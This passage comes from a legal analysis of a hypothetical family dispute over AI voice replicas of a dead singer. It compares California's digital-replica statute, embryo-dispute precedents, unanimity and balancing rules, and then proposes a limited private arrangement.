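Ben's signature alone would probably not be enough under the statute, though the label's lawyers could argue that it is. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the 2024 rule on digital replicas requires consent from "a person" entitled to give it, while the older rule on products and advertising requires consent from "the person or persons" entitled to do so. The lawyers could argue that Ben is such "a person". But both rules refer to the same provision on who may consent, which leads back to the requirement of more than half.

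Clara may have trouble enforcing the right with only a quarter share. But the statute also lets a company sue if it had an exclusive recording contract with a professional musician. If Anna recorded exclusively for one of the label's competitors, that competitor could bring the case itself, which might help Clara.

The result is different for the private replica. The older rule covers only uses on products or in advertising and selling, as Right of Publicity Roadmap's *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead* explains, so it doesn't cover Ben's conversations at home. The newer rule might, since its definition of a digital replica includes one in a "transmission". But a live conversation that nobody records is arguably neither an audiovisual work nor a sound recording.

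If a court disagreed, Ben would need consent. He could get it, because David accepts private use and the two of them hold 75%. Clara can't stop them. Anna's text message doesn't bind them either, because the statute doesn't make the heirs follow wishes that she never put in a will or contract.

Clara could also argue that the form transferred the right of consent to her, since the statute lets a person transfer "the right of consent, or portion thereof" by contract. If so, the shares wouldn't matter and she could refuse both replicas. The wording gives her some support, but the form made her controller of replicas on one company's service, so a court would probably find that it transferred no more than that.

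### What Clara can stop with the form

Clara would rely on *Bilbao v. Goodwin*. JURIST's *Connecticut Supreme Court upholds agreement in frozen embryo case* (2019) reports that the court enforced a choice a couple had made by initialing a box. Anna likewise initialed the form naming Clara.

Ben would rely on *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, in which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court found that a clinic form did not clearly represent what a couple wanted about four years later. Anna's form is more than four years old, and she remarried after signing it. But remarrying doesn't suggest that she stopped trusting her daughter, and in her text message she didn't mention who should decide. Clara would also use the form only to prevent something, not to make anyone a parent.

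The replica company should therefore follow Clara's refusal. Even the Supreme Court of Iowa, which lets people abandon embryo agreements, thought clinics should be able to rely on their forms until someone notifies them in writing of a change of mind. Anna gave the company no such notice, because she wrote only to a friend.

The form doesn't bind Ben, who never signed it. He can take his years of voicemails from Anna to another company, and the label can use its own software. Clara's veto therefore applies at only one company, unless she can persuade a court that the form transferred broader rights.

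### Unanimity and balancing

If all the survivors must agree, Clara's refusal stops both replicas. Whether Anna's mother counts as one of the survivors would matter only if Clara changed her mind. Clara could also stop a replica for the grandchildren, the only use that Anna may have wanted.

The Colorado Supreme Court rejected this rule for embryos, endorsing the criticism that the rule is "totally unrealistic" because people who could agree wouldn't be in court. Clara could also use her veto to bargain for a larger share of Anna's royalties.

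Under the balancing rule, the case against the public replica is clear, and a judge should refuse it. Ben wants it mostly for money, while Clara, David and their grandmother could hear Anna singing words she never chose whenever they turned on a radio. Anna's remark also counts against the replica.

The private replica is a closer case. Ben has lost his wife, and nobody else would have to hear the replica. He has more recordings of her than most widowers, though she is talking to him in only a few. Clara and her grandmother would suffer mainly from knowing that the replica exists. That distress deserves only a little weight, even though two people would feel it.

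The result depends on how the judge reads Anna's message. If it is a clear instruction, it decides the dispute and Ben loses. If it is only a casual remark, the judge weighs it with other considerations, and Ben probably wins with limits on how he uses the replica. Either reading is reasonable, though a single text containing the word "maybe" seems more likely to count as a remark. An appeals court that reviewed the decision as Brown did in *Elken* might well leave either ruling in place.

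The Iowa judges, who thought such decisions too personal for courts, would object to a court deciding this dispute at all. They would find it especially inconsistent for a judge to dismiss Anna's form as out of date and then choose between her husband and her daughter.

### The results side by side

| Rule | Ben's private voice replica | The label's public replica |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's wishes | No, though one for the grandchildren is possible | No |
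| California's heirs' shares | Yes | No |
| The signed form | Clara can stop it at one company | Clara can stop it at one company |
| Unanimity | No | No |
| Balancing | Probably yes, with limits | No |
| Single-source rule | No, though one for the grandchildren is possible | No |

No rule gives Ben and the label permission for the public replica, but some of the refusals are more secure than others. The refusal under the share rule depends entirely on David. The label could return with a more modest plan, like the one for the late singer Celia Cruz. *Celia Cruz's voice is entering the AI era* (Gardinet, 2026) reports that her estate's partnership with ElevenLabs caused controversy, and that the estate said AI would let her tell her own story but would not create new music. If a similar offer persuaded David, he and Ben could license it with their combined 75% share, though Anna's text message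 would count against it just as much as before.

The rules split more evenly on the private replica. Ben does best under the two rules that give Anna's remark the least weight. Deciding by the heirs' shares excludes it, and balancing allows his grief to outweigh it.

### Changing one fact at a time

If Anna had never signed the form, Clara would have no veto at the replica company, and the contract approach would have nothing to enforce. Both results in the contract row would change from a limited veto to no answer, and a court would have to use another rule. The other five rows would stay the same. Clara would still have her 25%, and her refusal would still prevent unanimity. The form didn't record what Anna wanted, so its absence wouldn't weaken the evidence of her wishes.

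**Suppose Anna was unknown.** She sang only at friends' weddings, and her voice had no commercial value. This version leaves out the record label, because a serious offer from one would be evidence that her voice was worth money. Instead, Ben wants to put the replica on a public website.

The result in the shares row now reverses for the public replica. Because there is no right of publicity to inherit, Ben doesn't need Clara's or David's consent under the California statute. The result for the private replica stays the same, because he could already go ahead. So California law would protect a wedding singer less than it protects a recording star from a public replica, though the wedding singer may have hated the idea just as much.

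None of the other rules depends on fame. A judge weighing interests would no longer count the label's money against Ben, but should still say no because the people visiting his website might be Clara's neighbors and her mother's old friends.

**Suppose Ben's private replica is already running.** He built it with another company soon after the funeral, and by the time Clara finds out, he has talked to it every night for a year.

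The unanimity rule is affected most. If leaving things as they are means letting the replica run, the result changes in Ben's favor. If it means pausing the replica and keeping the files, which better fits the reasoning behind the rule, Ben still loses and pays to store the files.

Balancing already favored Ben, and a year of use strengthens his case. But if he knew Clara objected and hid the use from her, the judge could count that as bad faith.

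Nothing changes under the rules based on Anna's wishes, because Ben's acting without her permission doesn't create it. The result under the shares rule also stays the same, and the form still doesn't apply to a company Anna never signed up with. Farid's position gets worse, because his messages may already have shaped the model.

### A limited private arrangement

The family could settle on a narrower arrangement than Ben asked for, with no public replica. David could let his daughters use a private one, based on the exception Anna had in mind. Ben would get a searchable archive of her real recordings, including her voicemails to him, but no system that writes new lines for her. Such a product shouldn't be hard to find. Shi and DiFranzo classified 45 of the 93 systems they audited as limited to scripts or recordings, though their sample included static memorial sites.

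The girls' replica would need some limits:

- Only the two girls may use it, with David present, and it may not contact anyone.
- It marks which answers are Anna's recorded words and which are generated.
- Nobody gives it Farid's messages or discusses him with it.
- Nobody posts clips or quotes it in a family argument as Anna's opinion.
- David and Clara review it after a year, and it ends when the younger girl turns 18 unless both girls want to keep it.

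Clara could be given the power to pause the replica if someone breaks these terms. That would give her part of the role her mother chose for her, if she is willing. David should also check how he would get the family's material back. Only 15 of the 93 systems in the audit offered clear export, and 25 showed no export option.

Ben would have to agree to all this, because California law probably lets him build his own replica. To make his promise binding, the children could give him something in return, such as copies of home videos that only they have, and put the exchange in a signed contract.

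Farid would have little left to complain about. Anna's mother should have the chance to speak before anyone builds the replica, and she could fairly complain if the family told her only afterwards. Disliking the idea doesn't entitle her to more than that.

The text Ben's wife sent is the best evidence of what she wanted, and she made no exception for him. His loss is still real, and he could fairly say that he has given up what he wanted most because of one offhand text, and that his conversations with the replica would not have troubled anyone outside his house.

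Clara's complaint is stronger. Anna chose her, in writing, to make this kind of decision. Clara has said no, but the arrangement goes ahead because David reads "maybe" as permission. David can answer that the form covered only one company and that Anna did mention the grandchildren. But if he is wrong about what she meant, his daughters will be talking to the chatbot that Anna said she would hate to become.
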